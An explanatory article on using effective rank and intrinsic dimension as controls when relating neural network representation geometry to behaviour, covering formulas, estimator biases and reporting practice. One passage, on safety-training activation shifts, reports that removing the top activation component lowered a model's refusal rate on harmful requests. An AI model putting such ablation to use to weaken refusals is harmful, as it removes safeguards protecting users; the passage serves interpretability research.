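# Effective rank and intrinsic dimension as controls in the study of neural network representation geometry

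## What a claim about representation geometry says, and how dimension can mislead it

Representation geometry is the study of the shapes that a neural network's internal activity forms across many inputs. Researchers measure a property of the shape, such as how sharply it bends or how tightly its points crowd together, and ask whether the property predicts what the network does. Many of these properties also change with the number of dimensions the activity occupies. Researchers can measure that number with effective rank or intrinsic dimension to check whether a geometric finding reflects more than a difference in dimension.

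### Layers and the activation cloud

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of steps called layers. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training automatically and gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

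The numbers that a layer produces for one input make up its activation vector. A layer of 100 units produces 100 numbers, so each input becomes a point in a space with 100 axes. The number of axes, which equals the layer's width, is called the ambient dimension. The school formulas for distance and angle also work in this space. If the network processes 5,000 photographs, the layer produces 5,000 points, which together form the activation cloud. Neuroscientists describe brain activity in the same way. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, treat the firing rates of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

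Language models process text as short pieces called tokens, and each token has its own activation vector at every layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of width 1,600, so a passage of 1,000 tokens gives 48 point clouds, each with 1,000 points in 1,600 dimensions.

A cloud is rarely equally wide in all directions. Its covariance matrix is a square table that shows how much each pair of coordinates varies together. We can use it to find the direction in which the cloud is widest, then the widest direction at right angles to that one, and so on for every dimension of the space. These are the principal directions. The variance along each one (the average squared distance from the centre, measured in that direction) is an eigenvalue of the matrix, and the eigenvalues listed from largest to smallest form the spectrum. A ball-shaped cloud has a flat spectrum, with all eigenvalues equal, while a cigar-shaped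 cloud has one large eigenvalue and many small ones.

### The general form of the claim

Most claims in this field are that a property G of the activation cloud correlates with a behaviour B across a set of models, layers or inputs. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means B rises in a perfect straight line with G and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in B that the best-fitting straight line accounts for.

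Curvature is one candidate for G. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (King, Fedorenko and Hosseini, 2026) studied it in GPT-2 XL and in Pythia-2.8B, whose layers have width 2,560. Successive tokens of a text give points that trace a path through the layer's space. The researchers subtracted each point from the next to get the steps of the path, measured the angle between each step and the one after it, and averaged three such angles. Their B was the model's uncertainty about the next token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many candidates. Uncertainty was greater where the path had bent more. The correlation held in both models but peaked near 0.15, in the middle layers, so curvature accounts for only about 2% of the variation in uncertainty.

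Neighbourhood density measures how crowded the cloud is around a single point. Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, computed it for words and sentences as the mean cosine similarity between an item and its ten nearest neighbours. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers compared density with a kind of robustness, measured as how many of its ten neighbours an item kept when they compressed the vectors, for example from 384 coordinates to 64. Items in denser neighbourhoods kept more of their neighbours.

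The angle between concept directions is a third such property. To find a concept's direction, researchers commonly take the average activation vector of texts that express the concept and subtract the average for texts that do not. Steering adds the resulting vector to the activations while the model writes, which can push its output towards the concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works better when the activation differences between individual pairs of texts point in similar directions. Angles were less useful for the harder task of predicting side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in how steering one behaviour altered another.

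B is most often accuracy. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared 52 image classifiers and used the dimension of the activations itself as G.

How dimension can mislead depends on what the researcher compares. Different models usually differ in layer width and in almost everything else. Within one model, dimension tends to change with depth, so any property that follows dimension will correlate with anything else that changes with depth. For example, *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (Cooper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes image classifiers that expand the dimension of their activations over roughly the first 70% of layers and compress it over the rest. When the comparison is across inputs to a single layer, as in the curvature study, every point has the same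 number of coordinates, so width cannot explain the differences, but the cloud of points may still spread in more directions around some inputs than around others.

### What high dimension does to angles and distances

If two vectors each have *d* coordinates, all independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√*d* in size. The cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, divided by the product of the two lengths. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so their sum is typically only about √*d* in size. Each length is also about √*d*, so the product of the lengths is about *d*. In 3 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.58, an angle of 55 degrees. In 2,048 dimensions, it is 0.02, and the angle is within about a degree of a right angle.

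The squared distance between two random points is a sum of *d* squared differences, and a sum of many independent terms stays close to its average. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, derives that the mean distance grows as √*d* while the spread around it stays roughly constant, so the spread relative to the mean shrinks as 1/√*d*, an effect called distance concentration. For points from a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, applied to each coordinate separately), the two formulas give these values.

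| Dimensions | Typical cosine between random vectors | Spread of distances, relative to their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 41% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 300 | 0.06 | 4% |
| 2,048 | 0.02 | 1.6% |

*Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates the effect with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25 and none is below 20. Each point's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point, and a little noise is likely to make a different point the nearest. Points slightly closer than average to the centre of the cloud become hubs, which are the nearest neighbours of a great many other points.

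Nearest neighbours can still be informative in high dimension. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives simulated cases in which the relative gap between the nearest and farthest points goes to zero, yet a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very likely to be its true one, because the real separation between points grows fast enough to outweigh the noise. Dimension does, however, change the value a statistic takes when there is no structure to find.

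One way dimension can mislead researchers is by making a single value look meaningful when chance would produce a similar one. Suppose a researcher finds a cosine of 0.03 between the directions for "honesty" and "politeness" in a layer of width 2,048 and concludes that the network keeps the two concepts apart. Two random directions in that layer would usually have a cosine about as close to zero. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, makes the point more generally for word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the embedding produce values of dimension and curvature that a researcher could mistake for evidence of structure.

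Dimension can also create a misleading correlation between geometry and performance. Imagine three networks of widths 64, 256 and 1,024, with random concept directions in all three. The typical cosines between directions will be 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031. If the wider networks are also more accurate, as one might expect, then accuracy rises as the overlap between concepts falls. Someone who plotted the three might conclude that networks do better by separating their concepts, even though the directions carry no information about concepts.

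### Three notions of dimension

A layer's width is often the wrong measure of its activations' dimension, because activations are not random draws from the whole space. Nielsen and colleagues found that distances between the internal vectors of real language models do not always concentrate, even in wide layers. The activations may occupy only a small part of the space, in either of two quite different senses.

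Effective rank counts the directions that carry appreciable variance. It depends on the spectrum, so it describes the cloud as a whole. One version is the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call a soft count in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. A direction with tiny variance adds almost nothing to the participation ratio but raises the strict mathematical rank by one. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a small region of the cloud, even if the cloud lies on a curved surface.

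A circle in three-dimensional space shows how ambient dimension, effective rank and intrinsic dimension differ. Its ambient dimension is 3. Its effective rank, measured by the participation ratio, is 2 because the circle lies in a plane and is equally wide in both directions of that plane. Its intrinsic dimension is 1 because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, one can only move clockwise or anticlockwise from any point on it. Twisting the circle out of its plane can raise its effective rank above 2, but its intrinsic dimension stays 1 because a single angle still specifies every position on it. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe such a case in mice, where the activity of the cells that track head direction forms a twisted ring.

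Intrinsic dimension can be larger than the participation ratio. For example, if points are scattered evenly over a flat sheet ten times as long as it is wide, the variance along the length is a hundred times the variance across the width. The participation ratio is then 1.02, close to the value for a line. The intrinsic dimension is still 2, because it takes two coordinates to locate a point on the sheet.

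In real data, these numbers can be much smaller than the width. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) had language models write variations on texts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and used another model to turn each variation into a vector of 768 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension of the variations was between 10 and 21 when Mistral-7B wrote them, and between 4 and 32 when Llama-3.2-1B did. These figures are for variations on single texts, so the intrinsic dimension of a whole collection of texts could well be higher.

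Which notion of dimension matters depends on G. Angles between points drawn from a cloud reflect its overall shape. For a Gaussian cloud centred on zero, the typical cosine is roughly one over the square root of the participation ratio, whatever the width. With 2,048 coordinates and a participation ratio of 25, cosines of 0.2 are ordinary, but someone who expected 0.02 based on the number of coordinates would mistake them for evidence of structure. Neighbourhood density depends on the cloud's shape close to a point, so intrinsic dimension is the more natural thing to check. Authors use many names for these quantities ("effective dimension", "embedding dimension", "global dimensionality"), and the same name can stand for different formulas, so it helps to check which formula a study used.

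### Confounders, mediators and controls

Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and also read better. Age is a confounder here, since it influences both quantities and makes them correlate even though bigger feet do not improve reading. One way to control for age is to compare children of the same age. If seven-year-olds with large shoes read no better than seven-year-olds with small ones, shoe size does not help predict reading skill once age is known. When the data do not divide neatly into groups, partial correlation can adjust for the confounder by calculation.

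Now suppose the question is whether growing older improves reading. Older children have had more lessons, and the lessons teach them to read. Lessons are therefore a mediator, a step on the path from age to reading. A researcher who compares only children with the same number of lessons may find that age makes no difference, but would be wrong to conclude that age has no effect, because the comparison holds fixed the lessons through which age improves reading.

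Dimension can be either a confounder or a mediator. Some sentences may sit in a region where the cloud spreads in many directions, which could both thin out their neighbourhoods and make their neighbours easy to lose under compression. Dimension would then confound the relationship between density and robustness. It would instead be a mediator if a training method pushed concepts apart, the separation made the cloud occupy more dimensions, and the extra dimensions made the network more accurate. Controlling for dimension would then hide a real effect of separation. The correlation shrinks under the control in both cases, so the shrinkage alone cannot show which case applies. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* makes the same point about medical studies, where distinguishing a confounder from a mediator depends on knowledge of the underlying mechanism. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A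 Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, show more generally that adding a variable to an analysis can bias the estimate of the effect being studied.

Training choices also affect dimension. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models and found that some training settings shift both effective rank and performance. One such setting is batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. A study that relates effective rank to performance may therefore need to control for these settings, even though other studies use effective rank itself as a control.

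An experiment can sometimes avoid this problem. King and colleagues altered individual activation vectors and measured the effect on curvature and on the model's uncertainty. The two moved together when the changes were aligned with the path, but not when the changes were in unrelated directions. In the main comparison of restricted changes, the aligned and unrelated changes each came from a two-dimensional space, so the number of available directions cannot explain the difference. This is better evidence than a correlation of 0.15. Most geometry claims rest on correlations alone, though, and for those one has to check how much of the claim remains after accounting for dimension.

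## Effective rank: definitions, computation and errors

Strict rank counts every direction in which the data vary at all, which *Covariance Kernels on Unordered Pair Spaces* (2026) notes is often too crude. Effective rank therefore gives less weight to directions with little variance. Del Giudice's (2020) tutorial explains it as the number of perpendicular directions of equal variance that would be equivalent to the data's unequal ones. A point cloud with an effective rank of 3 is about as spread out as a three-dimensional ball, and each formula for effective rank defines "as spread out" differently.

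All the formulas start from the spectrum. A researcher stacks *n* activation vectors as the rows of a table, subtracts each column's average, and runs singular value decomposition, which gives one singular value for each principal direction. Squaring the singular values and dividing by *n* gives the eigenvalues that make up the spectrum. The division does not affect effective rank, which depends only on the eigenvalues' relative sizes. But the number of samples limits how many eigenvalues can be non-zero. For example, 100 centred vectors have at most 99 non-zero eigenvalues, however wide the layer is.

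### Four formulas on one spectrum

Suppose a cloud has eigenvalues 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. They add up to 16, so the five directions account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16 of the variance. Call these shares *p*₁ to *p*₅.

The entropy rank is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ). The bracketed quantity is the Shannon entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly they divide the total. It is 0 if one direction holds everything and ln *k* if *k* directions hold equal shares, and the exponential turns ln *k* back into *k*. Here the entropy is 1.30, so the entropy rank is 3.67. Roy and Vetterli proposed the formula in *The Effective Rank* in 2007 for signal processing, where engineers often want to minimise the rank of a matrix. Standard numerical methods can minimise a quantity that changes smoothly, but not the rank itself, which jumps between whole numbers.

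The participation ratio is 1/Σ *p*ᵢ², which equals the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For the example it is 256/86, or about 2.98. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, traces it to Bell and Dean's 1970 work in condensed matter physics.

Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, or 1/*p*₁. Here it is 16/8 = 2.

The last formula counts the principal components, taken in order of decreasing variance, needed to reach a chosen share of the total variance. In the example, the first four components hold 93.75% of the variance, so the count is 4 for a 90% threshold and 5 for a 95% threshold.

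The table compares these values with those for two altered spectra. One has a dominant direction, with the first eigenvalue raised from 8 to 80. The other adds a long tail of 100 eigenvalues of 0.04 each, which together hold a fifth of the total variance.

| Formula | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 | Dominant direction | Long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank, from eigenvalues | 3.67 | 1.51 | 11.7 |
| Entropy rank, from singular values | 4.59 | 3.22 | 74.4 |
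| Participation ratio | 2.98 | 1.21 | 4.64 |
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 5 | 2 | 80 |

A tail of many weak directions barely changes stable rank, which depends on the tail only through its total variance, but it greatly increases entropy rank. Gowda and Mittal (2026) therefore report both in *Representations Have Trajectories*. They followed 4,084 small networks through training and counted a network's activations as fully collapsed only if their final stable rank was at most 1.05 and their final entropy rank was at most 1.5. Stable rank alone would not have been enough, because it can be close to 1 while many weak directions remain beside the dominant one.

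The participation ratio lies between the two. It squares the shares, which makes small ones almost negligible, so a long tail raises the participation ratio less than it raises the entropy rank. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also notes this difference. The component count is the most erratic. For the long-tailed spectrum, it is 80 at a 95% threshold but 5 at an 80% threshold.

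For any spectrum, stable rank is at most the participation ratio, which is at most the entropy rank. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves the second inequality and notes that the participation ratio and entropy rank agree exactly when *k* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.

The participation ratio can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension because it discounts weak directions. A long, thin, flat sheet, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 but a participation ratio close to 1. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports a participation ratio for coherent text below the intrinsic dimension given by TwoNN, an estimator that uses distances between close neighbours. The researchers took this to contradict the rule that intrinsic dimension cannot exceed linear dimension, so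 they did not interpret the participation ratio and relied on the number of components needed for 99% of the variance. But the rule concerns the number of directions that the point cloud occupies at all.

### Two entropy conventions under one name

Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition of entropy rank uses the singular values of a matrix, and it gives different results for the covariance matrix and the table of activations. The singular values of a covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, which give an entropy rank of 3.67 in the example. The singular values of the table of activations are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues, which are 2.83, 2, 1.41, 1 and 1. Taking square roots brings the shares closer together (34%, 24%, 17%, 12% and 12%), which raises the entropy rank to 4.59.

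Roy and Vetterli illustrate their measure with two strongly correlated variables, whose covariance matrix has a rank of 2 but an effective rank only slightly above 1. If the correlation is 0.99 and the variances are equal, the effective rank is 1.03 when computed from the covariance matrix and 1.28 when computed from the data matrix. The difference between the two values is much larger for point clouds with long tails, as the table above shows.

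Recent papers use both conventions. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), which tracks whether a language model's representations collapse during training, uses the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix. *SPHERE* (2026), on reinforcement learning, uses singular values, as do Gowda and Mittal. All three call the result effective rank. Balduzzi uses the term for the participation ratio, and Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, uses it for the number of components that reach 95%. The same cloud could therefore have an effective rank of 74 in one paper and 12 in another.

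### Why the average squared cosine is nearly a function of effective rank

The link between typical cosines and the participation ratio follows from a short calculation.

Take two independent vectors *x* and *y* from a Gaussian cloud centred on zero, and measure their coordinates along the principal directions, so that coordinate *i* has variance λᵢ. Their dot product is Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ. Each term has an average of zero and a variance of λᵢ², and the terms are independent, so the squared dot product averages Σ λᵢ². The squared length of each vector averages Σ λᵢ, so the product of the two squared lengths averages (Σ λᵢ)². The squared cosine is the squared dot product divided by the product of the squared lengths, so

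average squared cosine ≈ Σ λᵢ² / (Σ λᵢ)² = 1 / participation ratio.

The relation is approximate because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. It is accurate when the vectors have nearly equal lengths. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), which uses the same argument in quantum computing, gives the variance of the squared length as 2Σ λᵢ². The standard deviation of the squared length, divided by its mean, is therefore √(2/PR), where PR is the participation ratio. This is 10% for a participation ratio of 200 and 28% for 25. For the five eigenvalues above it is 82%, which is too large for the approximation to be reliable.

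The relation between the participation ratio and the average squared cosine becomes exact for any distribution if one first rescales every vector to length 1 and computes the participation ratio without subtracting the mean. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, used this fact to measure the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at successive positions in a text. The reciprocal of the average squared cosine rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text. They call this quantity intrinsic dimension, although it is a participation ratio. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) proves a matching identity for an entropy measure of language-model activations, which is the logarithm of a participation ratio.

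The average squared cosine and the participation ratio therefore provide essentially the same evidence. If networks with smaller average squared cosines perform better, so do networks with higher participation ratios, and controlling for the participation ratio will remove almost all of the relationship between squared cosine and performance. This applies to averages over many pairs of activations, but the cosine between two particular concept directions can be much larger or smaller than the participation ratio suggests. The average unsquared cosine is also different, because it is close to zero for a centred cloud of activations and otherwise mainly reflects how far the cloud's centre is from the origin.

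### Too few samples make effective rank too low

The link with cosines also shows what goes wrong in small samples. To compute the participation ratio of *n* vectors of length 1, one in effect averages the squared cosine over all *n*² pairs. These include *n* pairs that match a vector with itself, which have a cosine of 1. The result, which follows from the identity in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, is

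1 / estimate = 1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × average squared cosine between different vectors.

If the true participation ratio is 100, pairs of different vectors have an average squared cosine of 0.01. With 100 samples, pairing each vector with itself adds almost another 0.01, so the estimate is about 1/0.02 = 50. With 1,000 samples, it is about 91. The reciprocal of the estimate is roughly the true reciprocal plus 1/*n*, and this also holds approximately for centred Gaussian data, where the vectors vary in length.

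Chun and colleagues derive a more general version for neuroscience, where researchers record only some of the neurons in a brain region. This version adds a term for the reciprocal of the number of neurons. With 100 images and 100 recorded neurons, a true value of 100 is estimated as 33. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit in the layer, so only the number of inputs matters.

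The bias is worst for the clouds with the highest dimension, so it shrinks the differences between clouds. With 100 samples each, true values of 50 and 200 are estimated as 33 and 67, which reduces a fourfold difference to a twofold one and makes the estimate a weaker control. If the sample sizes are unequal, two identical clouds will appear to have different dimensions.

For vectors of length 1, the remedy is to leave out the self-pairs, as Lubana and colleagues do. Chun and colleagues extend the idea to centred vectors of any length. They write the numerator and denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of activations. The usual calculation includes some products that repeat an input or a neuron where the population formula requires two different ones. Their estimator averages only over products in which the inputs and neurons are all distinct. Centring introduces products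 of up to four inputs, so the estimator needs at least four inputs. The numerator and denominator are then correct on average, and only a small bias remains in their ratio.

The first test of the estimator used synthetic data with a true dimension of 50 and a little added noise. The estimate came close to 50 across a wide range of sample sizes, with a slight error when there were very few inputs or neurons. At 200 inputs and 100 neurons, the paper's bias formula puts the ordinary estimate at about 29.

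They then took subsamples from four sets of brain recordings, from mice, macaques and humans looking at natural images. The true dimension of these data is unknown, so they tested whether the estimate stayed the same as the subsample grew. The corrected estimate was the most stable of those compared. The last test used Llama 3, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages and a layer width of 4,096. Correcting for the number of inputs was enough, as expected when every unit is available. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low in every layer, but it still showed dimension rising towards the middle layers and falling afterwards. A small sample can therefore be adequate for comparing layers, even when the values are wrong.

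The correction assumes independent inputs, but tokens from the same passage have related activations, so 1,000 tokens from ten passages carry less information than 1,000 tokens from separate texts. The correction also applies only to the participation ratio. For the other formulas, a researcher can at least recompute the value on subsamples of increasing size and check that it levels off.

Noise has the opposite effect and raises the participation ratio. In a layer of width 1,000, a cloud with a variance of 1 in each of ten directions has a participation ratio of 10. Adding noise with a variance of 0.01 to every coordinate raises it to 39, because the noise is weak in any one direction but present in all of them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes both biases and removes them together by splitting the text samples into two halves and computing the participation ratio from the covariance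 between the halves. Noise that is independent in the two halves cancels on average. Chun and colleagues use the same principle with two recordings of each input, and point out that it fails for noise that persists from one recording to the next, such as slow drift.

### How formatting and centring change the result

Nakamura's study shows how much can depend on how the data are prepared. Nakamura wanted to find out how many directions in a language model's activations change with safety training. Developers often release a model in two versions, a base model that only continues text and an aligned model trained further to answer users and refuse harmful requests. Nakamura gave both versions the same 200 harmful requests, subtracted the base activation from the aligned one for each request, and counted how many components accounted for 95% of the sum of squared differences.

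An aligned model normally receives each request inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while a base model receives the bare text. The difference between their activations therefore reflects both the template and the training. When Nakamura used the template for both versions, the effective-rank ratio (the number of components divided by the layer width) fell by a factor of 3.9 in Llama, 2.0 in Gemma and 2.2 in Qwen. The table gives the number of components, averaged over layers.

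| Model | Template for aligned version only | Template for both | Template for both, mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 12 | 78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34 | 17 | 76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 34 | 16 | 80 |

The template's effect must have varied from one request to the next, because shifting every activation by the same vector would have added at most one direction.

Subtracting the mean had an even larger effect than matching the template, in the opposite direction. Safety training shifted the activations for all 200 requests in broadly similar ways. In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, the average shift alone accounted for at least 80% of the sum of squares, so few more components were needed to reach 95%. Once the average shift is subtracted, the 95% threshold applies to a much smaller remainder that is spread over many weak directions, so more components are needed to reach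 it.

Both numbers are correct. Llama's 12 components describe the whole change that training made, and the 78 describe how the change differs between requests. But only the centred version uses a true covariance matrix, so only it measures the shape of the cloud apart from its position. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its data for this reason. Chun and colleagues add that one can also centre by subtracting each input's average over neurons, which generally gives a different dimension.

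The centred counts of 76 to 80 components are less certain than the uncentred counts of 12 to 17, because Nakamura tested the effect of sample size only without centring. In a middle layer of Llama, the uncentred count was 9 with 50 requests, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200, so it seems to level off. Nakamura also resampled the 200 requests with replacement, which leaves only about 126 different requests in each sample. In a late layer of Qwen, this reduced the count from 49 to an average of 36. So 200 requests may be too few where effective rank is high, and the centred counts could well rise with more data.

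A component's share of the variance is also a poor measure of its importance to the model's behaviour. Removing the top component from Llama's activations lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 97% to 84%. With only the second component removed, the rate was 99%.

### What a paper must report

To reproduce an effective rank, a reader needs the exact formula, including the threshold for a component count or the choice between eigenvalues and singular values for entropy rank. The reader also needs to know the model, layer and token position the activations came from, the input format, and the training settings, which can change effective rank by themselves. A paper should also report the number of vectors, the number of separate texts they came from, and any correction for sample size. It should list every step applied before computing the spectrum, such as subtracting the mean,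 rescaling vectors to length 1, or giving each coordinate the same variance. If a paper combines several groups of inputs, it should state whether it averaged their effective ranks or pooled the activations first, because the two results generally differ.

"Llama's effective rank was 12" omits the prompts, the chat template, the token position, the centring, the threshold and the averaging over layers. A reader could check a fuller statement, such as "For 200 harmful requests, with the chat template applied to both models, an average of 12 components per layer held 95% of the uncentred sum of squared differences at the last prompt token." Publishing the spectrum as well would let others apply any of the effective-rank formulas to the same data.

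## Intrinsic dimension: estimators, scale and errors

Effective rank depends only on the spectrum, so a flat cloud and a curved one can have the same value. Estimators of intrinsic dimension instead use the distances between neighbouring points. The volume of a *d*-dimensional ball grows as the *d*th power of its radius, so doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by four and the volume of a solid ball by eight. If the points have an even density, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows with that distance in the same way, so *d* can be estimated from how fast the number grows.

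### How TwoNN works

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour (*r*₁) and second-nearest neighbour (*r*₂). The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to *r*₂.

Draw a ball of radius *r*₂ around a point. Exactly one other point lies inside it, and under constant density that point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. The chance that it lies within the smaller radius *r*₂/*x* is the ratio of the two volumes, which is *x*⁻ᵈ. But the nearest neighbour lies within *r*₂/*x* exactly when the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds *x*. The probability *F*(*x*) that μ is at most *x* is therefore

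*F*(*x*) = 1 − *x*⁻ᵈ.

The density has dropped out of the formula, so crowded and sparse regions of a cloud give ratios with the same distribution. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives a straight line through the origin with slope *d*:

−ln(1 − *F*(μ)) = *d* ln μ.

To estimate *d*, a researcher computes μ for all *n* points and sorts the values. *F* is approximately *i*/*n* at the *i*th smallest value. The researcher then plots −ln(1 − *F*) against ln μ and takes the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin as the estimate.

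Facco and colleagues leave the largest 10% of the ratios out of the fit because a few extreme values can tilt the line. They tested this on 2,500 points in 20 dimensions, some extremely far from the centre. The estimate was 6.05 with every ratio included and 22.16 without the largest tenth. For a 14-dimensional cube, the estimate changed only from 14.09 to 13.91, and for a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions it stayed at 2.01.

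The median ratio gives a quick estimate of the dimension. Half the ratios lie below it, so *F* is 1/2 and *d* = ln 2 / ln μ. A median of 1.07 gives about 10 dimensions, and a median of 1.035 gives about 20. If the second-neighbor distances were all 3.3% too short, the estimate would therefore double from 10 to 20. In 100 dimensions the median ratio is 1.007, and a shortfall of 0.35% would double the estimate.

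### Estimators that use more neighbours

Levina and Bickel's 2004 estimator extends the argument to *k* neighbours. Write *T*ᵢ for the distance from a point to its *i*th nearest neighbour. The estimate at that point, in the form given by Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, is

*d* ≈ 1 / [ (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ᵢ) ], with the sum running from *i* = 1 to *k* − 1.

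If the density is constant, the *k* − 1 nearer neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of radius *T*ₖ. The logarithms of *T*ₖ divided by each of their distances then average about 1/*d*, so the reciprocal of that average estimates *d*. For example, distances of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to the first three neighbours give logarithms of 0.223 and 0.105, which average 0.164, so the estimate is 6.1. Researchers usually average the reciprocals of these estimates over all the points and invert the result. With *k* = 2, this is TwoNN with an average instead of a fitted line.

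A larger *k* reduces random error, but the density must then stay constant over a larger region, and curvature has more effect. TwoNN uses only one ratio per point, so it needs many points. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, measured the random error on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a doughnut. With 47 points, the estimates averaged 2.01 with a standard deviation of 0.34, and with 2,000 points the standard deviation was 0.05.

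Grassberger and Procaccia proposed correlation dimension in 1983. To estimate it, one counts the pairs of points closer than a distance *r* for several values of *r*, then takes the slope of the log count against log *r*. Facco and colleagues point out that counting methods need a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension. In 20 dimensions, halving *r* leaves only about one in a million of the pairs counted.

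GRIDE uses ratios of distances to farther neighbours than TwoNN does, such as the fourth to the second or the 64th to the 32nd. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) derives the distributions of these ratios. GRIDE is less sensitive to noise than TwoNN, and repeating it with increasingly distant neighbours shows how the estimate changes with distance.

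### Why one cloud can give several answers

A sheet of paper is effectively two-dimensional at the scale of centimetres and three-dimensional at the scale of its thickness. A nearest-neighbour estimator measures dimension at the scale of the typical distance between neighbours, which shrinks as the number of points grows.

Facco and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 50,000 points on a flat sheet, to which they added slight noise in 20 directions. Subsamples of about 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2. In larger subsamples, the neighbours were so close that the noise made up a noticeable part of their distances, and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend estimating the dimension on subsamples of several sizes and looking for a plateau, a range of sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For 1,032 images of handwritten 2s, each with 784 pixels, the estimate plateaued at 13.4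 in subsamples of 300 to 500 images. The full set gave a higher value, which they attribute to noise.

Some data have no clear plateau. For 9,512 snapshots of a small RNA molecule in motion, the estimate was still rising slowly at the full sample size, where it was about 9.5 with one measure of distance between snapshots and 8.5 with another.

Changing *k* also changes the scale, because the twentieth neighbour is farther away than the second. The choice of *k* can affect findings as well as estimates, as it does for one of Loganathan and colleagues' results on text embeddings. When dimension is used as a control, all the point clouds being compared should have the same number of points and the same *k*.

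Duplicate vectors have *r*₁ = 0, which leaves the ratio undefined. Near-duplicates, such as two copies of a news story with different headlines, make *r*₁ very small and the ratio very large. If most points had a near-duplicate and the median ratio were 10, the estimate would be 0.3. Tight clusters of *k* or fewer points also lower the Levina-Bickel estimate, because the nearest neighbours lie inside the cluster and the *k*th lies outside it. In larger clusters, all *k* neighbours lie inside, so the estimate reflects the structure within clusters rather than their arrangement.

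### Why high dimensions give low estimates

Schulte and Rügamer drew sets of 5,000 points from solid balls of known dimension. TwoNN and the Levina-Bickel estimator both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew sharply as the true dimension increased. Changing *k* did not remove the error. With the true dimension fixed at 50, the number of coordinates made little difference. For flat clouds of 2,000 points, Kam and colleagues found TwoNN accurate up to 5 dimensions, where it gave 5.03, but it gave 7.50 for 8 dimensions. Estimates for Quigley's full-rank clouds in 300 dimensions were only 61 to 71.

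The error arises because points in high dimensions have no close neighbours. The table shows the distance from the centre of a solid ball to the nearest of 5,000 random points in the ball, and the median ratio that TwoNN would have to detect.

| True dimension | Distance to nearest point, as a share of the ball's radius | Median ratio of second to first distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4% | 1.414 |
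| 10 | 43% | 1.072 |
| 20 | 65% | 1.035 |
| 50 | 84% | 1.014 |
| 100 | 92% | 1.007 |

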